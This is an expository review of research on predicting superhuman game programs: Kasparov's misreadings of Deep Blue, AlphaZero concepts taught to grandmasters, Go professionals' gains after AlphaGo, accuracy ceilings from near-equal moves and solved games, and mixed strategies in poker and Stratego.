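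## How well people anticipate the programs

Garry Kasparov, who had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2, won the first game of their 1997 rematch. Near the end of that game, Deep Blue was losing and made a rook move with no visible purpose. Kasparov's team concluded that it must have looked some twenty moves ahead and rejected the more natural move because that lost too, though only after a very long forced line. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that, because of a bug, the program had failed to select a move and had played one at random.

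Kasparov lost the second game, resigning in a position that other analysts soon thought he could have drawn, and drew the next three. In the sixth he allowed a knight sacrifice that opening experts already knew to be strong. One explanation is that he expected the program not to play it, because programs of that era rarely gave up a piece without a concrete return. Deep Blue played the sacrifice from its opening book, rather than finding it by search, and won in 19 moves. The grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who worked on Deep Blue's openings, said years later that the team had entered the move in the book that same morning.

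In the first game, Kasparov attributed a random move to deep calculation. In the sixth, if that explanation is right, he may have judged the search correctly but still predicted the wrong move, because a person had chosen it. Both mistakes came from misidentifying which part of the machine had produced the move, rather than from misjudging the chess.

### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) have since given a few grandmasters a proper test. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach those ideas to top players.

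They represented each idea, or "concept", as a direction in the network's activations, much as a linear probe does, but without any human labels. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search liked best and compared it with lines that the search had examined and rejected. If some idea explains the choice, it should be more present along the chosen line. So they looked for a list of weights *v* that solves

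minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those after *t* moves of a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, leaves most of them at zero. (Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs a rule against that.) For ideas that the program avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

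To find complicated concepts, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This produced many concepts, but most were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

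The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then tried to reconstruct each concept from the activation patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of concepts survived both filters. However, the novelty filter compares games rather than people's knowledge, so a concept that grandmasters understand but seldom get to use could still pass.

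### Four grandmasters, before and after

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the four players by name in their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received puzzles on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage, but nobody told them what the concepts were. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move.

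| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These match rates are a poor guide to how well people anticipate AlphaZero in ordinary positions. The puzzles illustrate ideas that an earlier version of AlphaZero had mostly failed to apply, and the selection favours moves that surprise people. A grandmaster would match AlphaZero far more often in a set that included recaptures and other obvious moves.

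All four players improved. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for those rises and falls, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

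The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and there were only about four per concept. The players may also have learned something more general, that the answer in this experiment is usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players search for unobvious ideas anyway. That may be true, but the researchers could have settled the question by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then take the same final test. They ran this comparison on the early version of AlphaZero, and random positions helped it much less. They call the human part of the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

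The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another. A top-three rate would have counted those answers as successes.

### What the grandmasters missed

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The resulting position is almost the same, but with Black's pawn on h6. In one important line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is lost if it isn't. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two afterwards.

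By contrast, one grandmaster matched AlphaZero's move in the first stage but not in the final stage, on the same concept. In the first stage, the player correctly chose a pawn advance to g4 and understood the general plan, but missed the quiet queen move that came next in AlphaZero's line. In the final stage, the player considered a pawn move to a4 but rejected it because Black could answer with a rook move to c5. AlphaZero played the pawn move because its search rated the rook as badly placed on c5.

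Schut and colleagues suggest reasons for such misses. People look for quick, safe ways to convert an advantage because they have limited time and energy, while nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards a faster win. Grandmasters also tend to stick to one side of the board, value pieces by fixed rules and bring their king to safety early, and AlphaZero departs from these habits more readily. If the misses follow a pattern like this, a forecaster could partly correct for it by giving slow regrouping moves a higher probability than they instinctively would, though the experiment didn't test this.

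### Professional Go since AlphaGo

The large samples come from Go, where professionals have studied with superhuman programs since 2017. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) compared each of the first 30 moves in 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019 with the choice of Leela Zero, the Go program on which Leela Chess Zero was originally based. They split the games at February 2017, when an update made the program Leela the first superhuman Go program that anybody could download.

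Before that date, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points, or 30%, smaller. Professionals also played the program's first choice more often. An older and much weaker program, Crazy Stone, had brought no such improvement.

This study also lacks a clean control group, because every professional could use the new programs. Choi and colleagues compared players under about 27 with older ones, expecting the younger players to use the programs more. The share of moves matching Leela Zero's first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more among the younger players. The difference was 2.5 points for its top three choices and 1.8 for its top five. This suggests that the younger players were learning which moves the program ranks highest, not just how to choose reasonable ones.

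The effect was concentrated in the opening. The younger players' extra improvement in move quality averaged 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180, which implies about 0.02 per move for moves 31 to 180. A professional game lasts 216 moves on average, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a study of Korean professionals, so the first 30 moves are about a seventh of a game.

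### Understanding or memory?

If players had memorised the programs' moves, one would expect their opening play to improve. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this explanation in several ways. They had KataGo evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo.

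About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed those, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. They take this as evidence against memorisation, but memorisation alone could produce such a rise. Suppose professionals used to play a poor move in some standard position and have now memorised the program's move instead. The analysis includes the poor moves played before 2016 but excludes the memorised moves that replaced them, because those match KataGo's choice. This raises the average quality of the remaining moves.

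Two other results are harder to explain by memorisation. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games have reached a sequence by move 21 that no earlier game in the data contained. It also rose for replies to an opponent who had just played something other than the program's choice, where a memorised sequence should no longer apply.

Memory could explain some of the results even in these tests, because Go players learn standard corner sequences and can replay them in a game that is otherwise new. The professionals probably both memorised many of the programs' moves and got better at judging positions they hadn't studied. Only the better judgement would help them anticipate a program in the middle of a game.

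*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of style that extends beyond the opening. The researchers measured "strategic tension", or how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. They added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. They assigned strong links to areas whose forecasts changed together, and defined tension as the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix.

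Tension in professional games rose from 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo. Leela Zero's games are only slightly more tense than those of recent professionals. But in three simpler habits, professionals since 2016 have moved slightly away from how programs play. Games between a mixture of programs have more moves far from the previous stone, more moves near the edge and less contact with enemy stones.

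A player can come to resemble the programs in one broad respect without choosing the same moves. Tension alone is also a poor sign of skill, because random play produces more of it than professional play does.

### Choosing a move and guessing one

The 40% in Shin and colleagues' data is based on far more expert moves than any other match rate in these studies, but the players were trying to win, not to predict KataGo's moves. If a player has no idea how a program differs from a stronger version of themselves, the two tasks are the same, because their best guess is the best move they can find. After years of training with a program, a player's prediction may differ from the move they would choose. A professional may know that KataGo often plays a certain invasion and still avoid it because the fighting that follows is too hard for a person to handle. The figure also combines moves from seven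 decades, most of them before anyone could study with such a program.

Professionals use programs to predict their human opponents. In a 2019 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jinseo said he used a program to predict his opponents' early moves. This works better as more opponents learn their openings from the same programs.

None of these studies asked a large group of experts to predict a superhuman program's next move in ordinary positions from its games. The study of four grandmasters came closest, but it collected only 103 answers, and the positions were unusual. A better test would be easy to run. Strong players could watch a computer championship game and give probabilities for their top three candidates before each move is revealed. A human-move model such as Maia-3 and a short Stockfish search could answer the same questions. The comparison would show whether the experts'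 predictions add anything to those a laptop can make in a second.

### Do explanations help?

Researchers in explainable AI have run something closer to this test, with ordinary people and weaker programs. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues had 120 people watch agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and then predict what the agents would do. Causal explanations, such as that an agent builds one thing because it makes another possible, led to better predictions than simpler explanations or none.

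In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people in four groups watch an agent play a simplified strategy game. One group saw highlights on the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice, another saw the rewards the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

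The agents in these studies were not superhuman. This matters because a sentence can convey most of a player's reasons if they are simple, but a superhuman program's reasons can be complicated. For example, the reason for AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 is a queen sacrifice several moves later that works only with a pawn on h6. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters lines of moves without verbal explanations, partly to avoid explanations that might be wrong.

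### Seeing the point afterwards

The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who co-wrote a book on AlphaZero's games, has described what it is like for an expert to encounter the program's ideas. His examples come from *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, his commentary on a 2019 match between the programs Stockfish and AllieStein.

In one opening from that match, AlphaZero had earlier pushed a pawn from a3 to a4. Sadler writes that the move "took me some quality time to understand", and his other chess programs did not rate it highly. He worked it out by considering what White would do after Black's most natural reply. Advancing the pawn clears a3 for a rook, which can then move across the board to attack Black's king. AlphaZero's main line, which he checked later, contained this manoeuvre, though with another pawn move in between.

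Sadler hadn't predicted the pawn move, but once he saw it, he correctly worked out the plan behind it. Because AlphaZero is so strong, he could assume the move was good and look for the reason. Someone forecasting a whole line may therefore predict the later moves better after seeing the first.

The second example shows that an expert can miss an idea even in a line he has studied very seriously, as Sadler had with one line of the Grünfeld Defence. AlphaZero, playing Black, gave up a pawn on move 10 by advancing it to f4, an idea he says he "never dreamt of". For some time he couldn't tell whether the move was sound or a desperate gamble in a bad position. Magnus Carlsen later tried it in a fast game against Wesley So.

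Sadler does better with patterns that recur. In another game he recognised a type of position that AlphaZero had often won, in which White gains space near Black's king, fixes a pawn on h6 and then breaks through on the other side of the board. AllieStein won the game in this way. But Sadler picked his examples after the games because they were striking, so they can't show how often a forecast of such a plan would be correct.

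Strong players can find a purpose in a move that has none, as Kasparov did with Deep Blue's rook move, which is a reason to be careful with explanations made after the fact. Researchers could measure this by showing grandmasters a program's real moves mixed with plausible decoys, asking them to explain each one, and then asking which were real. If the grandmasters explained the decoys just as convincingly, their explanations of the real moves would tell us little about how the program will play.

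## Forced moves, near-equal moves and solved games

Every predictor described so far, from a second copy of the program to a grandmaster, does better in some positions than in others. A recapture is easy to predict, but in a quiet position with four sensible moves, an expert may be right only a third of the time.

### The number of legal moves

A random guess is less likely to be right when there are more legal moves. During AlphaZero's training, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the policy, scaled in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. They set it to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, which implies that shogi typically has about twice as many legal moves as chess, and Go about ten times as many. A random guess that succeeds 3% of the time in chess would succeed about 0.3% of the time in Go.

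Most legal moves are never serious candidates. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) measured the entropy of AlphaZero's policy over the first 20 plies of chess, under the normal rules and several altered ones. Dividing this entropy by 20 and raising e to the result gives the effective number of moves per ply, which is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same uncertainty.

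| Rules | Entropy over 20 plies | Effective moves per ply |
|---|---|---|
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 27.89 | 4.0 |
| Normal chess | 28.58 | 4.2 |
| Pawns may never advance two squares | 38.95 | 7.0 |
| Normal chess, random legal moves | 64.96 | 26 |

Removing the pawns' double step reduces the number of legal moves but makes the policy much less certain, probably because slower pawns create fewer threats that need an answer. Allowing the double step everywhere adds legal moves and makes the policy slightly more certain. These figures describe the policy before search, so the moves AlphaZero finally plays may be more predictable.

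### From value gaps to probabilities

What matters more is how far the best move stands above the others. The softmax formula turns move values into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(vᵢ/T) / Σ e^(vⱼ/T)

Here vᵢ is the value of move *i* in centipawns, the sum runs over the legal moves, and T sets how random the choice is. If T is 10, a move that is 10 centipawns worse than another is about 37% as likely to be chosen.

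Suppose two positions have four legal moves each. In the first, the moves are worth 30, −50, −60 and −70 centipawns. In the second, they are worth 30, 28, 26 and 24. The table gives the accuracy ceiling for each.

| Noise (T) | One good move | Four near-equal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 33% |
| 100 | 45% | 26% |

Even when a program always plays the same move in a given position, the softmax formula can describe the uncertainty of a predictor who has no copy of the program and doesn't know exactly how it values each move. If the program's values differ from the predictor's by independent errors that follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), softmax gives the exact probability that each move has the highest value. T then measures how unsure the predictor is about the program's values, rather than how randomly the program plays.

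The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025) report that a formula making each move's probability a power of the best move's probability fits people's choices markedly better than softmax. Both formulas give tied moves equal chances, but people play each tied move only about 0.62 times as often as the one the engine lists before it. With four tied moves, that raises the best possible match rate from 25% to 45%. The notes connect this preference for earlier-listed moves to shallower searches, in which the tied moves often had different values.

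The gap can change as a search gets deeper. *depth of satisficing* gives an example from the 2008 world championship match, where Vladimir Kramnik captured with a knight and lost the game. Stockfish 6 rated the capture as good for him at depths 9 to 14, then found the refutation at depth 15. A predictor who stops at depth 14 could confidently predict the wrong move.

### Forced sequences

The rules alone rarely force a move in chess. Fewer than 0.3% of the 160,000 positions that Whittington and Schröder sampled had only one legal move. Most moves that players call forced have legal alternatives that lose something important. In checkers, the rules force moves more often because a player who can capture must do so.

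A run of forced moves makes a whole line predictable. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports that the effective number of moves per ply under AlphaZero's policy was 3.3 over the 20 plies after White opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and 4.4 after White opened by developing the king's knight. Over 20 plies, this difference compounds to about 340 times as many plausible continuations after the knight move.

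Much of the difference comes from the Berlin Defence, a solid reply to the pawn move. AlphaZero's policy gives an unusually high probability to one Berlin line that runs to White's 11th move. The line requires castling, which brings the king to safety. When the researchers banned castling and retrained AlphaZero, the knight move led to only 2.7 times as many plausible continuations as the pawn move.

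Some starting positions are also much harder than others to play without a mistake. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* applies softmax to the best two moves at each turn, with T = 10, and sums the negative base-2 logarithm of the best move's probability over the first 20 plies. The totals for the 960 starting positions range from 2.6 to 17.2 bits. A player who chose between the top two moves with these probabilities would find the better one every time in about 1 in 6 attempts from the easiest position and about 1 in 150,000 from the hardest.

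These figures understate the difficulty when more than two moves are close. In the position with four near-equal moves, the best move has a probability of 55% if only two moves are counted, but 33% if all four are.

### Opening, middlegame and endgame

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) applies the same two-move formula to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and adds up the bits over the next eight plies of Stockfish's expected line. At the paper's setting for experts, the total starts at around 4 bits, or a typical probability of 71% per ply. It falls after the opening, stays low through the middlegame and rises again after about ply 100.

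The late rise may come from level endgames in which several moves kept the draw, so it may not contradict Heinz's finding that programs changed their choice least often in endgames. Barthelemy's games average only about 95 plies, so the figures beyond ply 100 come from the longer games, many of which probably reached such endgames. Moves can be very hard to predict in a drawn endgame with free king moves, even though they can be very easy to predict when there is only one winning plan.

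For experts, high totals were most common when the game was balanced, with an evaluation close to zero. About 64% of the positions were within one pawn of equality.

### Comparing chess, shogi and Go

Strong Go programs are not much harder to predict than strong chess programs, even though Go has far more legal moves. In *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go*, Cazenave (2021) trained networks on games that KataGo had played against itself and tested them on one position from each of 100,000 other games. The networks matched KataGo's move in 54% to 61% of positions, and the formula he fitted to these rates approaches about 64% as networks grow. His network with 4.5 million parameters reached 58.2%, while a Chessformer network of similar size reached 58.5% when predicting Leela's moves in chess.

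KataGo's own policy gives similar results. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) compared the policy's first choice with the move chosen by a 100,000-visit search in every position from four games, including AlphaGo's game with move 37. The strongest network tested matched the search in 58–64% of positions, depending on the game.

Match rates for strong shogi programs are hard to find. The closest substitute is from Crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, as in shogi. A network in *Exploring the Performance of Deep Residual Networks in Crazyhouse Chess* (2019) matched 54.1% of 500,000 moves by a version of Stockfish.

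| Game | Target program | Source of positions | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per evaluation | People's games | 57–63% |
| Chess | Leela, 600 positions per move | Its own games | 58.5% |
| Crazyhouse | Stockfish variant | Its own games | 54.1% |
| Go | KataGo in self-play | Its own games | 54–61% |
| Go | KataGo, 100,000 visits | Four games, three of them between people | 58–64% |

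The positions in the table come from different sources, so the table doesn't show that the games are about equally predictable. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that a measure in Regan's statistical model of how strongly the best move stands out averaged 53.3% in typical human games and 49% in games between computers. Programs' own games therefore seem to contain fewer moves that are easy to predict.

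AlphaZero chose moves with some randomness during self-play training but not in matches, so the highest achievable accuracy may be lower for predicting its self-play moves than its match moves. In Go, the empty board is symmetric, so a first move near a corner has three or seven exact equivalents, and a predictor is marked wrong if it names a different one from the program's.

Games also lack a common scale of strength. *The New Chess World Champion* describes an older attempt at one, which counted the steps from a beginner to the world champion, where a player one step above another scores 75% against them. Chess had 11 steps, shogi 14 and Go 25. A program two steps above the best human could be much closer to perfect play in one of these games than in another.

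A fairer comparison would use the same program design for all three games and the same number of simulations per move. The test positions should come from games the program played itself, with one position from each playing, spread evenly from the opening to the end. Researchers could run the program many times on each position to measure the accuracy ceiling, and count symmetrical moves as one. They would also need predictors of equal size, trained on equal amounts of data.

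Researchers would compare the match rate divided by the ceiling. If a predictor scores 58% in both chess and Go, but the ceilings are 80% and 70%, it reaches 73% of the ceiling in chess and 83% in Go. For predictions given as probabilities, researchers could subtract the entropy of the program's choices from the predictor's log-loss. Repeating the test with longer searches would show whether the ranking of the games depends on the programs' strength.

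### When the result is known

Researchers have worked out the result of perfect play in some games. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in 2007 that checkers is a draw. Their proof covers the starting position but not every position that players could reach.

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold six each, and the first to line up four wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 4.5 trillion. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, stored the result of every position in an 89.6-gigabyte table, which one processor core computed in 47 hours. Similar tables cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

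Even such a table may not be enough to predict the next move. In the pawn ending, for example, moving the king to either d6 or f6 wins.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) measured this effect in Go endgames that a solver can work out exactly. In one set of 345 positions, KataGo with a search of 100 visits always chose a move that kept the best possible result. The solver also identifies the moves that improve the position most, but predicting that KataGo would play one of them would have been right only 74% of the time.

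A table can also mispredict a strong program's move because the program makes mistakes. On 22 harder puzzles, most with only one or two correct moves, KataGo found a correct one 74% of the time. More search didn't always help, and in one puzzle KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one when it searched longer. Husna and Müller also note that when John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, two top programs that people had thought almost perfect turned out to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

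### Shortest wins and other tie-breakers

A program that always takes the shortest win is easier to predict than one that chooses randomly among winning moves. Suppose four moves win, in 5, 7, 7 and 9 turns. The best possible match rate is 25% for the random program and 100% for the one that takes the shortest win. Alongside the table, Böck supplies a search that finds the fastest win or the slowest loss.

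In a symmetrical Connect Four position, every move outside the middle column ties with its mirror image, which wins or loses just as quickly. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) adds a fixed tie-breaking rule that selects one move in every position, so a predictor who knows the rule can name the move exactly.

What the program counts also matters. Some chess tables count the moves to checkmate, while others count the moves to the next capture or pawn move, which restarts the count for the fifty-move rule. In the pawn ending, d6 and f6 tie under the second method because White can advance the pawn on the next turn after either move. Counting to checkmate might separate them, since the pawn's column is closer to one edge of the board than the other.

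A rule that picks the shortest win can't choose between moves in a drawn position. In checkers, perfect play from the start reaches only drawn positions, so a program needs another way to choose, such as taking the first drawing move on its list.

Many strong programs, including AlphaZero, don't look for the shortest win. In a version of chess that let players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen when it was already winning. In another version, stalemating the opponent counted as a win instead of a draw. AlphaZero won 37% of its decisive games that way, often when it could have given checkmate.

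AlphaGo was similarly known for slack moves once it was winning. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen explain that the network did not favor efficient moves once the win was secure, though people first took the slack moves for mistakes. Later Go programs, including KataGo, also estimate the final score, which can lead them to favor larger wins.

### Are perfect players more predictable?

Better play removes one source of prediction errors. A perfect player never gives up a win or a draw, so a predictor with a complete table of results can exclude every move that does. When only one move preserves the result, all perfect players must choose it.

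A counterargument is that perfect knowledge makes many moves exactly equal. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) points out that with unlimited search depth, a chess evaluation could only be a win, a draw or a loss. The best two moves would then have the same evaluation unless the second led to a worse result. A 20-centipawn difference between two drawing moves, which helps to predict today's programs, would disappear.

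Both effects appear in the softmax example. The table below assumes that today's program uses T = 10 and that the perfect player chooses at random among moves with the same result.

| Position with four legal moves | Ceiling for today's program | Ceiling for a perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best move draws, but the program rates all four within 6 centipawns | 33% | 100% |
| All four draw, but the program rates one 20 centipawns above the rest | 71% | 25% |

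If a perfect player chooses at random among *k* moves that preserve the result, no predictor can expect to be right more than 1/k of the time. In chess, *k* is probably large in most ordinary opening positions, since the best programs draw so many games from balanced starts despite choosing different moves. Such a player would therefore probably be harder to predict there than Stockfish is. It would be easier to predict in sharp positions, where most moves lose.

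Real programs don't have to choose at random among moves of equal value. A perfect program with a fixed tie-breaking rule would be completely predictable to anyone with a copy. It might also choose drawing moves that give a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong, and a predictor could learn that pattern. Without a copy or knowledge of the rule, a predictor would gain little from becoming a better chess player, because the only remaining uncertainty would be about which of the equal moves the program would choose.

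Go may have fewer equally good moves than chess, because a program can maximize its margin of victory as well as its chance of winning. Two winning moves are then equal only if they lead to the same final score. In chess, all winning moves are equal unless the program also takes into account how long the win takes.

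## Hidden information, randomised play and partners

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a program can always break ties the same way without revealing anything hidden. In poker, a fixed habit would reveal the player's cards. If a player bets heavily only with strong hands, the others will soon fold to every heavy bet. Strong programs for games like poker therefore use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. An opponent who can't see the program's cards can at most predict how often it will take each action, and even an exact prediction of those frequencies may not help the opponent win.

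### A bet the size of the pot

Suppose two poker players are down to the last bet. Player A is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or a worthless one, and player B can't tell which. A may bet the size of the pot. B can then fold, which gives A the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand takes everything.

Let the pot be 1, and let b be the share of A's bets that are bluffs, meaning bets with the worthless hand. A call wins 2 against a bluff (the pot and A's bet) and loses 1 against the strong hand. Compared with folding, calling gains on average

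2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

| Share of bets that are bluffs | Average gain from calling, in pots |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| 1/4 | −0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | +0.5 |
| All | +2 |

When one bet in three is a bluff, B does equally well by calling, folding or tossing a coin to decide, so B gains nothing from knowing how often the bets are bluffs. If half the bets are bluffs, B should always call, which gains half a pot on average.

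B has to randomise too. A bluff risks 1 to win 1, so A should bluff more if B calls less than half the time, and less if B calls more often. Suppose A bets every strong hand and half the worthless ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff, and B calls half the bets. Neither player can then do better by changing only their own strategy, which is what Nash equilibrium means. A wins three-quarters of the pot on average, compared with half if there were no betting.

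Someone who predicts a strong hand every time A bets is right two times in three but makes no money from it. B would profit from knowing which bets were bluffs, but that requires knowing A's cards. Calling the bluffs and folding to the rest would earn B an average of two-thirds of a pot per bet.

Even a predictor who sees A's cards can't foresee every action, because A decides at random whether to bluff. The best possible accuracy is 75%, which a predictor can also reach without seeing the cards by always saying "bet". Seeing the cards does lower the best possible log-loss, from 0.56 to 0.35.

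Frequencies also take a long time to learn by watching. If 36% of A's bets are bluffs instead of 33.3%, B gains 0.08 pots per bet by always calling. To tell these two frequencies apart with reasonable confidence, for just one bet size in one kind of situation, B would need to see A's cards on about 1,250 bets, and poker players usually don't show their cards when everyone else folds.

### How poker programs find their frequencies

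The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation. A program plays against itself and keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the program's current mixture of actions. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its total, leaving out any whose total is negative.

Suppose A bluffs with half of its worthless hands while B calls 40% of bets. A bluff earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and not betting earns 0, so the mixture earns 0.1. The total for bluffing rises by 0.1 and the total for not betting falls by the same amount. If both started at zero, A now bluffs every time. B's totals then begin to favour calling, which makes bluffing unprofitable again. The strategies keep swinging, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their averages over all rounds approach an equilibrium.

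Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Brown and Sandholm first computed a strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bet sizes as the same. During a hand, Libratus solved the rest of that hand in more detail. Overnight it worked out better replies to bet sizes its opponents had been using, so how often it chose each action could change from one day of the match to the next.

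Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It looked only a few moves ahead and allowed for several ways each player might continue from there. Before acting, it calculated what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets would reveal as little as possible about the hand it actually held. This calculation is practical because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible starting hands.

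*Student of Games* describes a program that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard with one method. Its search is guaranteed to get closer to the best mixed strategy with more computing power, and experiments with a very small form of poker confirmed the improvement. A copy given less time may therefore choose the same actions with different frequencies.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the board and then moves them one at a time. Two pieces reveal what they are when they fight, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program can't work through them all as Pluribus does with poker hands.

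DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains that its training repeats three steps. The first adds a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy, the second solves this altered game, and the third makes that solution the new reference. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the network has one output for the expected result and three for deciding how to arrange the pieces, which piece to move and where to move it. DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash's play approaches a Nash equilibrium, which makes it very hard to exploit, and that it reached the all-time top three on the Stratego site Gravon.

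Ataraxos was the first program to clearly beat the best human players at Stratego. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced it in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025) and described it more fully in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (2026). They also note that most strong players had left Gravon before DeepNash played there, and that DeepNash lost 9 of its 28 games at the 2023 world championship, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

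Ataraxos draws its starting arrangement at random from one network's probabilities. Before each move, a second network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out its candidate moves against them. It then adjusts its policy for the current position and draws a move from the result. The new policy π is the one that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − β · KL(π, π₀)

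Here q(a) is the estimated value of move *a*, π₀ is the network's original policy, and ρ is a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its moves at random. The last two terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to keep the new policy from moving too far from π₀ and ρ.

The penalty that pushes the program toward random play also matters during training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its choices became much less varied. It then had trouble learning further and was often easy to exploit.

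Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* explains that Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for weaknesses from game to game. A three-time world champion considered this a large handicap for the program.

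Twenty games are too few to learn much about such a strategy. Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time. Even if Niemeijer had seen all 20 arrangements after the games, they would have narrowed this figure only to between about 46% and 88%. The program also randomly mirrors its arrangement from left to right, so before the first move nobody can guess which side the Flag is on with better than 50% accuracy.

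A longer test used Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player. Niemeijer scored 45% over 50 games against a version without search, then 33% over another 50 against the version with search. Both versions drew their arrangements from the same network and played in a similar style, so he started the second series with relevant experience, but it didn't make up for the program's extra strength.

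Players could describe the program's style afterwards. Compared with people, it more often puts valuable pieces near the front and its Flag in a back corner, keeps its Scouts longer, and stalls persistently when behind. An opponent can use these tendencies to predict the kind of game it will play. But an opponent most needs to know which piece is which, and players found this unusually hard to tell from the program's movements.

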